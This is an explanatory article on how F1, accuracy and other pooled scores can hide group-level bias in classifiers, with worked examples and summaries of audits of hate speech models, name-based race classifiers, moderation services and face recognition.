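# Group-level bias that F1 and other overall scores fail to reveal in classifiers

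## What does an F1 score measure, and how can it hide a difference between groups?

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories. It may mark an online comment as hateful or harmless, or a scan as showing a disease or not. Developers test a classifier on cases that already have an answer they take to be correct. They usually summarize the results in one overall score, which they use to choose between classifiers. F1 is one of the most common scores, particularly in work on text.

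Group-level bias is a difference in how often a classifier errs, or in how sure it is of its answers, between cases connected with different social groups, such as women and men or Muslims and Christians. The group can be the people a text describes, the people who wrote it or the people who labelled it. An overall score combines all the cases, so it can stay high even when the classifier fails far more often on one group. This happens in deployed systems, but a small made-up example shows the arithmetic most clearly.

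### From four counts to one score

For example, a hate speech classifier might be tested on 1,000 texts, 800 describing group A and 200 describing group B. Of these, 200 of the group A texts and 50 of the group B texts are hateful. Both groups therefore have a base rate, the share of cases that are truly positive (here, hateful), of 25%.

Each of the classifier's answers lands in one of four boxes, which together make up the confusion matrix. A hateful text that the classifier flags is a true positive (TP), and one that it lets through is a false negative (FN). A harmless text that it flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it leaves alone is a true negative (TN). Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hateful, TP/(TP+FP). Recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags, TP/(TP+FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which simplifies to:

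F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the smaller of the two. A classifier that flagged all 1,000 texts would have perfect recall and a precision of 0.25. Its F1 would be 0.40, while an ordinary average would be 0.625.

*A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) traces F1 to a 1979 book on information retrieval by Van Rijsbergen. A search engine's true negatives are the irrelevant documents it correctly leaves out. Their number is close to arbitrary, so it made sense for the measure to ignore them. Ignoring them makes less sense in content moderation, where each true negative is a harmless text that stays up. In an example from *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026), a classifier with 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives has an F1 of 0.900 whether the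 test set contains no true negatives or 10,000.

Very different classifiers can also have the same F1. Christen and colleagues describe two that both score 0.769 on the same 1,000 cases. One has a precision of 0.942 and a recall of 0.650, so it rarely raises a false alarm but misses about a third of the positives. The other has a precision of 0.654 and a recall of 0.933. They advise never reporting F1 without precision and recall, and using it only where mistakes on one of the two categories do not matter. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, had already called F1 unsuitable for most contexts.

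Two more ratios are useful for comparing groups because they measure errors on hateful and harmless texts separately. The false negative rate is the share of hateful texts that the model misses, FN/(TP+FN), which is one minus recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags, FP/(FP+TN), which, unlike F1, takes true negatives into account.

Machine learning papers also report "macro" and "micro" F1. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each category, treating that category as the positive one. Micro F1 pools the counts from all categories before computing the score, and when every case has exactly one label, it equals accuracy, the share of correct answers. In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) reviewed 42 overview papers from SemEval, a yearly series of language-processing competitions, and found that macro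 F1 was the most frequent metric. Fewer than a quarter of the papers gave a formula for their metric. This is a problem because two formulas are called "macro F1", and their results can differ by as much as 0.5.

People often choose macro F1 because it gives small categories as much weight as large ones. In a three-category example from Baygin and colleagues, micro F1 is 0.890 and macro F1 is only 0.707, because the smallest category has an F1 of 0.444. But these are categories of answer, such as hateful and harmless, rather than groups of people. Each category still mixes texts about group A with texts about group B, and macro F1 does not score them separately.

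### Pooled F1 is a weighted average

What happens when someone computes F1 over both groups at once? Write w for the denominator of F1 within one group, so that w = 2TP + FP + FN. The group's F1 is then 2TP/w, which means that its 2TP equals w times its F1. Pooling adds up the numerators of the two groups and adds up their denominators:

pooled F1 = (w_A × F1_A + w_B × F1_B) / (w_A + w_B)

Pooled F1 is a weighted average of the group scores, where each group's weight w is 2TP + FP + FN. This equals (TP + FN) + (TP + FP), the number of actual positives in the group plus the number of positives the model predicts there. Opitz writes the denominator of F1 in this form for a single category. True negatives add nothing to the weight, so a group with many texts but few actual or predicted positives has little effect on pooled F1.

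Here are three models on the test set of 1,000 texts. All three have a pooled F1 of 0.80.

| Model | Group | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | A | 160 | 40 | 40 | 560 | 0.80 | 20% | 6.7% |
| Model 1 | B | 40 | 10 | 10 | 140 | 0.80 | 20% | 6.7% |
| Model 2 | A | 175 | 25 | 25 | 575 | 0.875 | 12.5% | 4.2% |
| Model 2 | B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 125 | 0.50 | 50% | 16.7% |
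| Model 3 | A | 160 | 40 | 40 | 560 | 0.80 | 20% | 6.7% |
| Model 3 | B | 48 | 2 | 22 | 128 | 0.80 | 4% | 14.7% |

Model 1 does equally well on both groups. Model 2 misses half of the hateful texts about group B and flags one in six of the harmless ones. The weights under Model 2 are 400 for group A and 100 for group B, so the pooled score is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.80. Compared with Model 1, a gain of 0.075 in group A offsets a loss of 0.30 in group B because group A has four times the weight.

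Another overall score would not reveal the difference either, because Models 1 and 2 have the same confusion matrix when the two groups are combined: 200 true positives, 50 false negatives, 50 false positives and 700 true negatives. Both models have an accuracy of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy (the average of recall on the hateful texts and recall on the harmless ones) of 0.867. Baygin and colleagues chart 22 metrics derived from these four counts, and none of them can distinguish the two models without a breakdown by group.

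Pooled F1 hides a group's errors even more when that group has few positives. Suppose that group B still had 200 texts but only 10 hateful ones, and that the model did as well on group A as Model 1 does. If it flagged nothing in group B, it would miss all ten hateful texts and pooled F1 would be 320/410, or 0.78. If it caught all ten with no false alarms, pooled F1 would be 340/420, or 0.81. Pooled F1 would therefore differ by only about 0.03 between a model that misses every hateful text in group B and one that classifies the whole group correctly.

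In that calculation, group B's weight was 10 when the model missed every hateful text and 20 when it caught them all. A hateful text adds two to its group's weight if the model catches it and one if it does not, so misses reduce the weight of the group in which they occur. Christen and colleagues raise the related objection that F1 can also be written as a weighted average of precision and recall, with weights that depend on the output of the classifier being tested. They compare this to measuring with an elastic ruler.

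Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, found the effect in real comments. They trained classifiers to detect hate speech against religious groups. The only hateful examples at the start were 50 comments that targeted Muslims. Nine selection methods then each chose another 1,000 comments for labelling. They tested whether the final classifiers also recognised hate against the seven other groups in the data, such as Jews, Christians and atheists. Five methods ended with F1 scores between 0.12 and 0.18, none significantly worse than the best, but their recall on the other seven groups ranged from 0.10 to 0.55.

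These classifiers are weak, with precision below 0.2 throughout, and the test set had only 63 hateful comments about the seven groups, so the exact figures should be read with some caution. Still, the method with a recall of 0.55 had a statistically significant advantage across 25 runs, which F1 did not show. The largest subgroup also influences overall scores outside hate speech. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (2026) reports that, in benchmark tests on data with a rare positive category, ordinary F1 and balanced accuracy most closely followed performance on the largest subgroups of that category.

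### Equal F1 with unequal errors

Computing F1 separately for each group and requiring equal values would catch Model 2 but not Model 3, which has an F1 of 0.80 in both groups.

Those two scores come from different mixes of errors. In group B, Model 3 misses only 2 of the 50 hateful texts, a false negative rate of 4% against 20% in group A. But it wrongly flags 22 of the 150 harmless texts, or 14.7%, against 6.7% in group A. The formula for F1 adds FP and FN together, so the score depends on how large their sum is relative to TP, not on the mix of the two. In both groups the sum is half of TP (80 against 160 in group A, and 24 against 48 in group B). Group B's low number of misses offsets its high number of false alarms, so F1 is the same for both groups even though Model 3 is more than twice as likely to wrongly flag a harmless text about group B as one about group A.

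Whether Model 3 is worse than Model 1 depends on what happens to flagged texts. If they are deleted, Model 3 removes harmless texts about group B. If they are only sent to a human moderator, group B might even be better off, because the model misses far less hate against it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction for other decisions, suggesting that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. F1 cannot settle which model is better because it combines the two kinds of error.

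### Unequal F1 with equal errors

F1 can also differ between groups when the classifier's error rates are the same. Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in each of two groups of 1,000 texts. In the first group, half the texts are hateful. The classifier catches 400, misses 100 and wrongly flags 50 harmless texts, which gives an F1 of 0.84. In the second group, one text in ten is hateful. The classifier catches 80, misses 20 and wrongly flags 90 harmless texts, which gives an F1 of 0.59. The score is lower only because a larger share of the second group's texts are harmless, so there are more texts to flag wrongly. Baygin and colleagues calculate F1 with the same two rates for base rates down to 0.1%, where it is 0.016.

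With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, the dependence looks like this:

F1 = 2br / (b(1 + r) + (1 − b)f)

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) gives an equivalent formula. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) points out that macro F1 has the same weakness, because each score in the average depends on the base rate.

A gap in F1 between two groups is therefore ambiguous. It can come from worse treatment, a lower base rate or both, and telling these apart requires the base rates and the two error rates. For example, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracy from 0.61 to 0.92 across subgroups of medical cases. Base rates ranged from 0.08 to 0.61, which alone could account for part of the spread in accuracy. But recall ranged from 0.10 to 0.98, and a difference in base rates does not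 by itself change recall, so base rates could not explain all of the differences between subgroups.

There is also a limit on how much equality a model can deliver when base rates differ. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an identity that holds for any classifier. In the terms used here it reads:

false positive rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

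If two groups have the same precision and recall, they also have the same F1, but their false positive rates must differ if their base rates do. With precision and recall both at 0.8, the false positive rate is 6.7% at a base rate of 25% and 20% at a base rate of 50%. A developer who tuned a model until F1, precision and recall matched across these groups would make actual negatives in the group with the higher base rate three times as likely to be wrongly flagged.

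Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because these rates differed, any cut-off with equal precision for both groups had to produce some imbalance in their error rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a worked example of how large the imbalance can be. With base rates of 50% and 30% and one shared cut-off, precision is fairly close, at 73.1% and 68.5%, but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. The false negative rate is higher for the second group, at 52.6% compared with 28.2% for the first.

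### What the decision threshold discards

All these counts start from yes-or-no answers, but many classifiers first produce a probability, such as a 0.95 probability that a text is hateful. The answer is then usually yes if the probability is at least as high as a threshold, often 0.5 (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*). The probability that a model gives to its own answer is its confidence, and low confidence means high uncertainty.

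If a model gives two hateful texts probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55 of being hateful and flags both, each adds one true positive to F1. The score doesn't reflect that the first prediction was nearly certain and the second was little better than a coin toss.

For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer, coded as 1 or 0. Lower is better. A correct answer given with 0.95 confidence scores (1 − 0.95)², or 0.0025, while one given with 0.55 confidence scores 0.2025, eighty-one times as much. A wrong answer scores worse when confidence is higher, with 0.9025 at 0.95 and 0.3025 at 0.55. The score for a test set is the average over its cases.

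The idea comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by forecasting something other than what they believed. His version adds up the squared distances for every category, both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the values above.

Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. About 80% of the answers a well-calibrated model gives at 0.80 confidence are correct. A well-calibrated model can still be useless. If a model gave every one of the 1,000 texts a 25% probability of being hateful, it would be perfectly calibrated on this test set but would never flag anything. Models that make the same decisions can also differ in calibration. Baygin and colleagues built three versions of one model that make identical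 decisions at a threshold of 0.5, each with an accuracy of 0.769. One is well calibrated, one is underconfident and one is overconfident. Their Brier scores are 0.157, 0.170 and 0.168, while F1 would be the same for all three.

Pooling can also hide group differences in calibration and the Brier score. A model might give every answer with 0.80 confidence and be right on 85% of 800 texts about group A but only 60% of 200 texts about group B. Over all 1,000 texts it is right 80% of the time, so its calibration looks perfect. The pooled Brier score is also an average of the group scores, weighted by the number of texts in each group.

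Few evaluations look at probabilities in this way. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, and fewer than 15% used the Brier score. Accuracy was the most common metric at two of the three. The researchers argue that accuracy is a poor fit for most real decisions, because a fixed threshold builds in one view of how bad a false positive is compared with a false negative. The Brier score equals the average loss from a model's decisions over all such views, if the user sets the threshold to match each one.

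Some evaluators avoid choosing a threshold by using a score that summarises performance across all of them. The area under the precision-recall curve is a popular choice, but it reintroduces the base rate problem. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that this area favours groups with higher base rates once the imbalance between groups is severe enough.

Model 1 has looked fair so far because its F1, false negative rate and false positive rate are the same in both groups, and 90% of its answers are correct in each. If its confidence is 0.95 in every answer about group A and 0.55 in every answer about group B, none of the counts in the table changes, but the Brier score is 0.0925 in group A and 0.2125 in group B. If the threshold then rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the results for group A do not change, but the model no longer flags any texts in group B.

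## Where have good overall scores concealed unequal errors?

Like the invented Model 2, real classifiers have had strong overall scores but much worse results for one group. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, as hate speech classifiers. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, but two missed hateful statements about women much more often than identical statements about other groups.

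### One sentence, seven groups

The test set was HateCheck, 3,728 short English texts that Röttger and colleagues released in 2021. Many of the texts come from templates, sentences with a slot for the name of a group. Wang and Song focused on the 421 templates that are used for all seven of HateCheck's groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. In HateCheck, 325 of these templates are labelled hateful and 96 harmless, whichever group fills the slot.

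This makes it an identity-controlled test, which repeats each sentence with only the named group changed. In ordinary test data, by contrast, a gap in error rates could arise because the texts about one group are harder to classify than those about another.

Wang and Song measure the gap with what they call within-template excess error. An error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0. For a group g:

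excess error of g = average over templates of (error on g's version − average error on the other six versions)

They calculate it separately for hateful templates, where an error is a miss, and for harmless ones, where an error is a false alarm. If a model misses a statement about women but catches the other six versions, that template adds 1 to the sum for women and −1/6 to the sum for each other group. If it misses all seven versions, the template adds nothing to any group's sum. A difficult sentence therefore affects the result only if the errors depend on the group.

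The table gives Wang and Song's main results for the hateful templates, with 95% intervals in brackets. A template counts as reversed if swapping the group changed the model's answer at least once.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, all of HateCheck | Hateful templates reversed | Excess misses, women (points) | Excess misses, immigrants (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
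| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

DeepSeek had the best overall score but a clear gap for women, while MiniMax had the worst overall score and the fewest reversals. The four scores are close together, so their exact order doesn't mean much, but someone choosing a model by balanced accuracy would have had no reason to prefer MiniMax, which treated the groups most alike.

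A gap of 8.3 points barely affects the overall score. Over the 325 hateful templates, it amounts to about 27 more missed statements about women than about the average other group. Those templates produce 2,275 texts across the seven groups, so 27 extra misses lower recall on those texts by 1.2 points and balanced accuracy by 0.6 points. MiniMax lost points on a different kind of text. It wrongly flagged 27 of 173 texts that quote hate speech to challenge it, and these errors were spread evenly across the groups.

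Hy4's misses also look systematic. HateCheck links some statements to misspelled versions, and Hy4 tended to get both right or both wrong, with a correlation of 0.55 (zero would mean the errors were unrelated). Nine of Hy4's 32 misses about women were spelling variants. The intervals in the table may be somewhat too narrow because they treat each template as separate evidence.

### The reasons the models gave

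Each model also had to give a short reason for its answer, so Wang and Song could compare the reasons given for a missed statement with those given for the same statement about another group. They used fixed text patterns to find reasons that mentioned a protected group, and others that denied a group was the target or treated the statement as personal.

When DeepSeek, GLM or Hy4 failed to flag a statement about women, its explanation used language of denial or personal dislike in 56% to 73% of cases. When the same model correctly flagged the same template for other groups, its explanation used such language in at most 7% of cases. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as dislike of a specific individual, but the version about trans people as aversion to a group. The same contrast appeared in 22 of 30 templates for Hy4 and 9 of 16 for DeepSeek.

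Wang and Song accept that a language model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer, so they treat the reasons only as the criteria that a model states. The reasons show what a human moderator would read when checking the decision, but they don't explain where the gap came from.

### Is "women like you" an attack on women?

HateCheck's label for this sentence is debatable. "I really can't stand women like you" is often a complaint about one person. "Woman" is the ordinary word for an adult female, so "that woman" may only point someone out. Speakers usually have no need to mention that someone is trans, so "that trans person" suggests that being trans has something to do with the hostility. If so, changing the group also changes the sentence's meaning, and a careful human reader might label the versions differently too.

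Wang and Song stress that the models flagged exactly the same words when those words were about other groups. This shows that the models were not following a general rule that "people like you" refers to an individual. But that alone does not answer the objection that the same words can mean different things.

Other results weaken the objection more. Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is plainly about women in general. The models also did not usually treat personal abuse as non-hateful. All four flagged "She should be killed" as hate speech, although HateCheck counts it as non-hateful because it does not target a protected group. GLM flagged that sentence but not "I really am just going to murder that woman", which it called an exaggerated expression of frustration with an individual. Those two answers do not seem to follow a consistent distinction between personal and group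 abuse.

The ambiguity probably explains some but not all of the gap. Calculating the gap without the ambiguous phrasings would help show how much is left, but Wang and Song do not do this.

### A definition did not close the gap

One possible explanation is that the original prompt left unclear what "hate speech" covered. To test this, Wang and Song reran the 2,947 texts with HateCheck's definition in the prompt. That definition lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics.

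Hy4's excess miss rate for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, while GLM's hardly changed. Neither drop was statistically significant. Wang and Song conclude that the definition left the gap intact, but the intervals are wide enough that Hy4 and DeepSeek could each have truly improved by up to about four points. It is safer to conclude that the definition did not eliminate the gap, since both models still missed significantly more statements about women.

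Under the definition, abuse must also target people for being part of a group. DeepSeek relied on this condition when it did not flag the threat to murder "that woman", but it flagged the same threat against members of all six other groups.

Adding the definition raised Hy4's excess miss rate for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model missed 13 statements it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants were not on the list. A developer who added this definition to help one group would have reduced protection for another, and would have noticed only by checking the results for each group.

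### False alarms and the mix of test sentences

Gaps in false positive rates mostly disappeared when groups were compared on the same templates. Across all of HateCheck's non-hateful texts, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. On the templates shared by all seven groups, its excess false positive rate for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

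Much of the original gap came from the choice of test sentences. Eight of GLM's 13 false positives about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups, so they raise the false positive rate for those groups alone.

The false alarms are still harmful. If a group uses reclaimed slurs online and a classifier removes posts containing them, its members lose more legitimate posts than other people do. Identity control tests only whether naming a different group changes the decision. An ordinary comparison of error rates also captures differences in how people write, provided the test data resemble real posts. Evaluators need both, because a classifier that misunderstands reclaimed slurs needs a different fix from one that tends to overlook hatred of women.

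Wang and Song note that the original HateCheck study found the same gap for women in 2021, in classifiers based on BERT, an earlier type of language model. Those classifiers got abusive statements about women wrong about twice as often as those about other groups. Wang and Song call the problem structural because it has persisted across such different systems, though MiniMax's results suggest that it is at least avoidable. All four of the newer models come from Chinese companies, and the templates are much tidier than real social media posts, so the figures are a poor guide to how often such errors occur on a platform.

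### When refusals drop out of the score

A classifier can also look accurate by leaving difficult cases unanswered. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) gives an example from tests of tools that guess people's race from their names. Social scientists use such tools to study representation, for instance among elected officials or cited authors. Because race is both the group and the predicted label, the F1 score for the label "Black" is also a score for that group.

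The main test used 5,000 Black, 5,000 White, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters from North Carolina, whose registration records include the race they report. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, was correct for 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest figure of any tool. But it labelled only 50.5% of all the voters in the test. For most of the rest, it either refused or answered "Unknown", which the instructions allowed.

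Coverage was also uneven. Haiku labelled 82% of Hispanic voters and 71% of Asian voters, but only 33% of White voters and 25% of Black voters. Its F1 for Black voters was 0.79 among the people it labelled, again the best of any tool, but fell to 0.29 when unlabelled Black voters counted as missed.

Haiku labelled about 1,250 of the 5,000 Black voters and identified about 840 of them correctly, which leaves 410 misses. It also wrongly labelled about 37 other people as Black. F1 is then 1,680 / (1,680 + 37 + 410), or 0.79. This calculation leaves out the 3,750 Black voters Haiku did not label. Counting them as misses raises the total number of misses from 410 to 4,160 and lowers F1 to 1,680 / (1,680 + 37 + 4,160), or 0.29. Precision is 95.8% in both versions because only the number of misses changes.

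The right figure depends on what happens to the unlabelled cases. If another tool or a person handles them, a refusal is not a final error. Some people might also prefer that a model refuse to guess anyone's race. But if a researcher drops the unlabelled people and counts the rest, 0.29 is the more appropriate figure. Black voters made up 25% of the full sample of 19,998, which also included 2,000 people in other categories, but their share based on Haiku's labels was 9.7%.

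Haiku also looked better than its competitors because it skipped difficult names. Pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files, labelled every voter and was correct for 78.5%. On the voters both tools labelled, pyethnicity was correct for 90.0% and Haiku for 89.3%. When Pipal and colleagues restricted pyethnicity to the half of the sample where its confidence was highest, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

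The wording of the request can also greatly change a score that leaves out refusals, even when the model stays the same. In a trial with 200 names, telling Haiku that the labels were for aggregated academic research raised the share of names it labelled from 50% to 82%, but accuracy on the labelled names fell from 80% to 61%. When the request asked for "ethnic or cultural background", Haiku labelled only 1% of names.

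Even a breakdown by group can miss some bias, because refusals may not be random within a group. The Black voters for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" had an average age of 55.0, compared with 50.1 for all Black voters. White voters in the sample were on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, but Haiku's labels overstated that difference by 6.0 years. Pipal and colleagues attribute 4.4 of those years to the missing labels and the rest to wrong labels. Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity's almost removed the error in the age estimate. It did not correct the wrong labels, so the combined labels still understated the difference in Democratic registration between White and Black voters by about half.

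### Commercial moderation services

Many websites buy moderation tools from large technology companies, whose services return scores for each text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services between March and August 2024 with more than five million queries. It used four datasets, each with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, and reported F1, accuracy, error rates and the area under the ROC curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, so it does not depend on a threshold. The reported F1 figures match the macro F1 calculated from the error rates.

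On Civil Comments, a dataset of comments from news sites, Amazon's service had an F1 of 92.2% and an AUC of 97.4%. For individual groups, Hartmann and colleagues used a "pinned" AUC, calculated on texts about one group mixed with an equal number from the whole dataset. Amazon's pinned AUC ranged from 96% for texts about disabled people to 85% for texts about LGBTQIA+ people, with 89% for texts about Muslims and 86% for texts about Black people.

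All eight groups scored below the overall AUC of 97.4%. This is possible because the overall figure came from 50,000 comments across the dataset, many of which were not about any of these groups, while the group analysis used 19,228 comments. The general texts in each pinned test can also dilute a group's results, and the researchers acknowledge that the measure has limitations. The measure shows that performance differed between groups, but not how many more errors a group would face at a particular threshold.

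The error rates show larger differences. Google's service had an overall false positive rate of 39.1% on ToxiGen, a dataset of mostly machine-written statements about minorities. The test included 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic texts about Jewish people, and the service flagged 385 of the 400, including at least 185 of the non-toxic ones. Its overall F1 on the dataset was only 62.7%, which would have given a buyer some warning that it performed poorly, but not that it flagged almost every text about Jewish people.

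Good scores did not always carry over to other datasets either. Perspective, a moderation service from Google's sister company Jigsaw, had an F1 of 87.7% on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw also published. On ToxiGen its F1 was 55.5%, and it missed 75.4% of the toxic texts. Many ToxiGen texts express hostility without slurs or threats. A test set with few such texts would provide little evidence of how well a service protects the groups they target.

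In an identity-controlled test, Hartmann and colleagues also swapped words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority, as in "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great", and compared the toxicity scores. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the scores from all five services. The average increase for "gay" was 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Latino people tended to lower the scores compared with "white".

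These results differ from Wang and Song's finding that most gaps in false alarms disappeared under identity control. The two audits tested different systems and measured different outcomes. Hartmann and colleagues compared scores, which can rise without crossing the threshold for a flag, while Wang and Song compared final decisions. The audits agree in one respect. Google's service often flagged harmless texts about Muslims, but swapping "Muslim" for "Christian" did not raise scores as much as the researchers expected. They suggest that other words in those texts may have caused the false alarms.

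Swapping words works as a test only if the two sentences mean the same thing apart from the group, an assumption that "women like you" calls into question. Hartmann and colleagues state this assumption and used mainly short, explicit sentences to make it more plausible. Their figures describe the services in 2024, and the companies may have changed the services since.

### Face recognition

The best-known early case is *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. Overall accuracy ranged from about 88% to 94%, but the systems misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men and between 21% and 35% of darker-skinned women. The full gap appeared only when the researchers broke down the results by gender and skin type together. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office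 using outdated Cognitec software*, the study prompted the US standards agency NIST to assess demographic differences in face recognition in 2019.

More recently, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reported on the software that UK police use to search custody photos for an unknown person's face. The laboratory took photos of 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people and of women and men. In the 3,513 searches where the database contained the volunteer's photo, the software ranked the right photo first 3,510 times, or 99.91%.

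This figure is a form of recall, because it covers only searches for people who are in the database. It does not measure how often the software returns someone else when the person is not there. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database and measured how often the software returned at least one match above a given similarity threshold. The table shows both rates as percentages. A correct match counts if it was among the top two results.

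| Threshold | Correct match, Asian | Correct match, Black | Correct match, White | False match, Asian | False match, Black | False match, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97.9 | 86.9 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 43.7 | 51.0 | 11.6 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software found the correct person about equally often in all three ethnic groups, but false matches were much more common for Asian and Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, a large difference that the figure for all Black people hides. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, but the difference was statistically significant. Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed the false matches, but it also made the software miss more correct matches, particularly for Black people.

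A false match mainly affects the person whose custody photo comes up, who could become a suspect. The laboratory points out that who is affected depends on whose faces the police search for as well as on the software. It estimated who would come up as the top false match at a threshold of 0.7 if searches followed the ethnic and gender mix of arrests. Black women would make up 9% of those people, although they were only 1% of the people in the arrest figures behind the estimate. White men would make up 29%, compared with about 69% of the people in the arrest figures.

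The test does not show how often such errors happen in police work. The test photos were generally clear, while police may search with images from security cameras. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the real database is also about a hundred times larger. It holds some 19 million images and is searched some 25,000 times a month. Staff must check each result and look for other evidence before acting on it.

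The same summary says that the software returned the correct match in over 99% of searches at the setting police use. The summary gives no rates for the bias, saying only that the software was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". The Home Office had bought a replacement that it says can run without significant differences between groups. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces had earlier persuaded officials to reverse a measure that reduced the bias, after complaining that it produced fewer potential suspects.

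## Why can two models with the same score treat groups differently?

As the invented Models 1 and 2 showed, an overall score limits how many errors a model makes but not which groups they affect. Two models with the same accuracy can also disagree about many individual cases. When two models give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is wrong, so two models that are each wrong on 10% of cases can disagree on up to 20% of cases.

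*Model Multiplicity* (Black, Raghavan and Barocas, 2022) is named for the situation in which several models are equally accurate at a task but differ in their individual predictions or overall properties. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) illustrates this with a small artificial dataset, on which two classifiers each get 80% of the cases right but disagree on 29%. One classifier's false positive rate is 32 percentage points higher for the first group than for the second, while the other's is 25 points lower. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would be deciding at random which group was worse off.

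### Training the same model again

Developers often make this choice without knowing it, because training involves chance. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator, can determine a model's initial settings and the order of the training examples, so changing the seed produces a different model.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on test data resembling the training data. These models may behave differently in other situations, and developers can't tell them apart using the usual test.

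In one study, researchers trained the language model BERT from scratch five times, then adapted each version 20 times to the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, changing only the random seeds. All 100 models had an accuracy between 0.960 and 0.965. The researchers then gave them sentences in which "he" or "she" might refer to a person described by profession, and measured how much the pronoun's gender affected the answer. The correlation between this effect and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.26 in one model to 0.51 in another. Earlier work had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across different types of models, so changing the seed affected the correlation about as much as changing the type of model.

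A model's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with its reliance on gender (the rank correlation was 0.08, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.28). The test of reliance measures how closely a model's associations follow employment statistics. It does not measure how many more errors the model makes about one gender than the other.

In a second experiment, D'Amour and colleagues compared the accuracy of ten versions of a model that identifies skin conditions, again changing only the seed. Across the versions, accuracy varied more for some skin types than it did overall, so some versions looked less equal across skin types than others. Chance differences in a small sample could explain the extra variation for one of these skin types, which had 437 cases, but were less likely to explain it for another, which had 798 (p = 0.03). The researchers describe these results as exploratory.

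### How often does the seed decide?

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, tested how often changing the random seed changes a moderation decision. They trained one toxicity classifier 40 times on the ToxiGen dataset and kept the 35 versions with error rates close to that of a published reference model. They trained a second classifier 20 times on comments released by Jigsaw and kept 16 versions. They compared the versions' answers on four datasets.

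| | 35 versions trained on ToxiGen | 16 versions trained on Jigsaw data |
|---|---|---|
| Texts on which at least two versions disagreed | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between any two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

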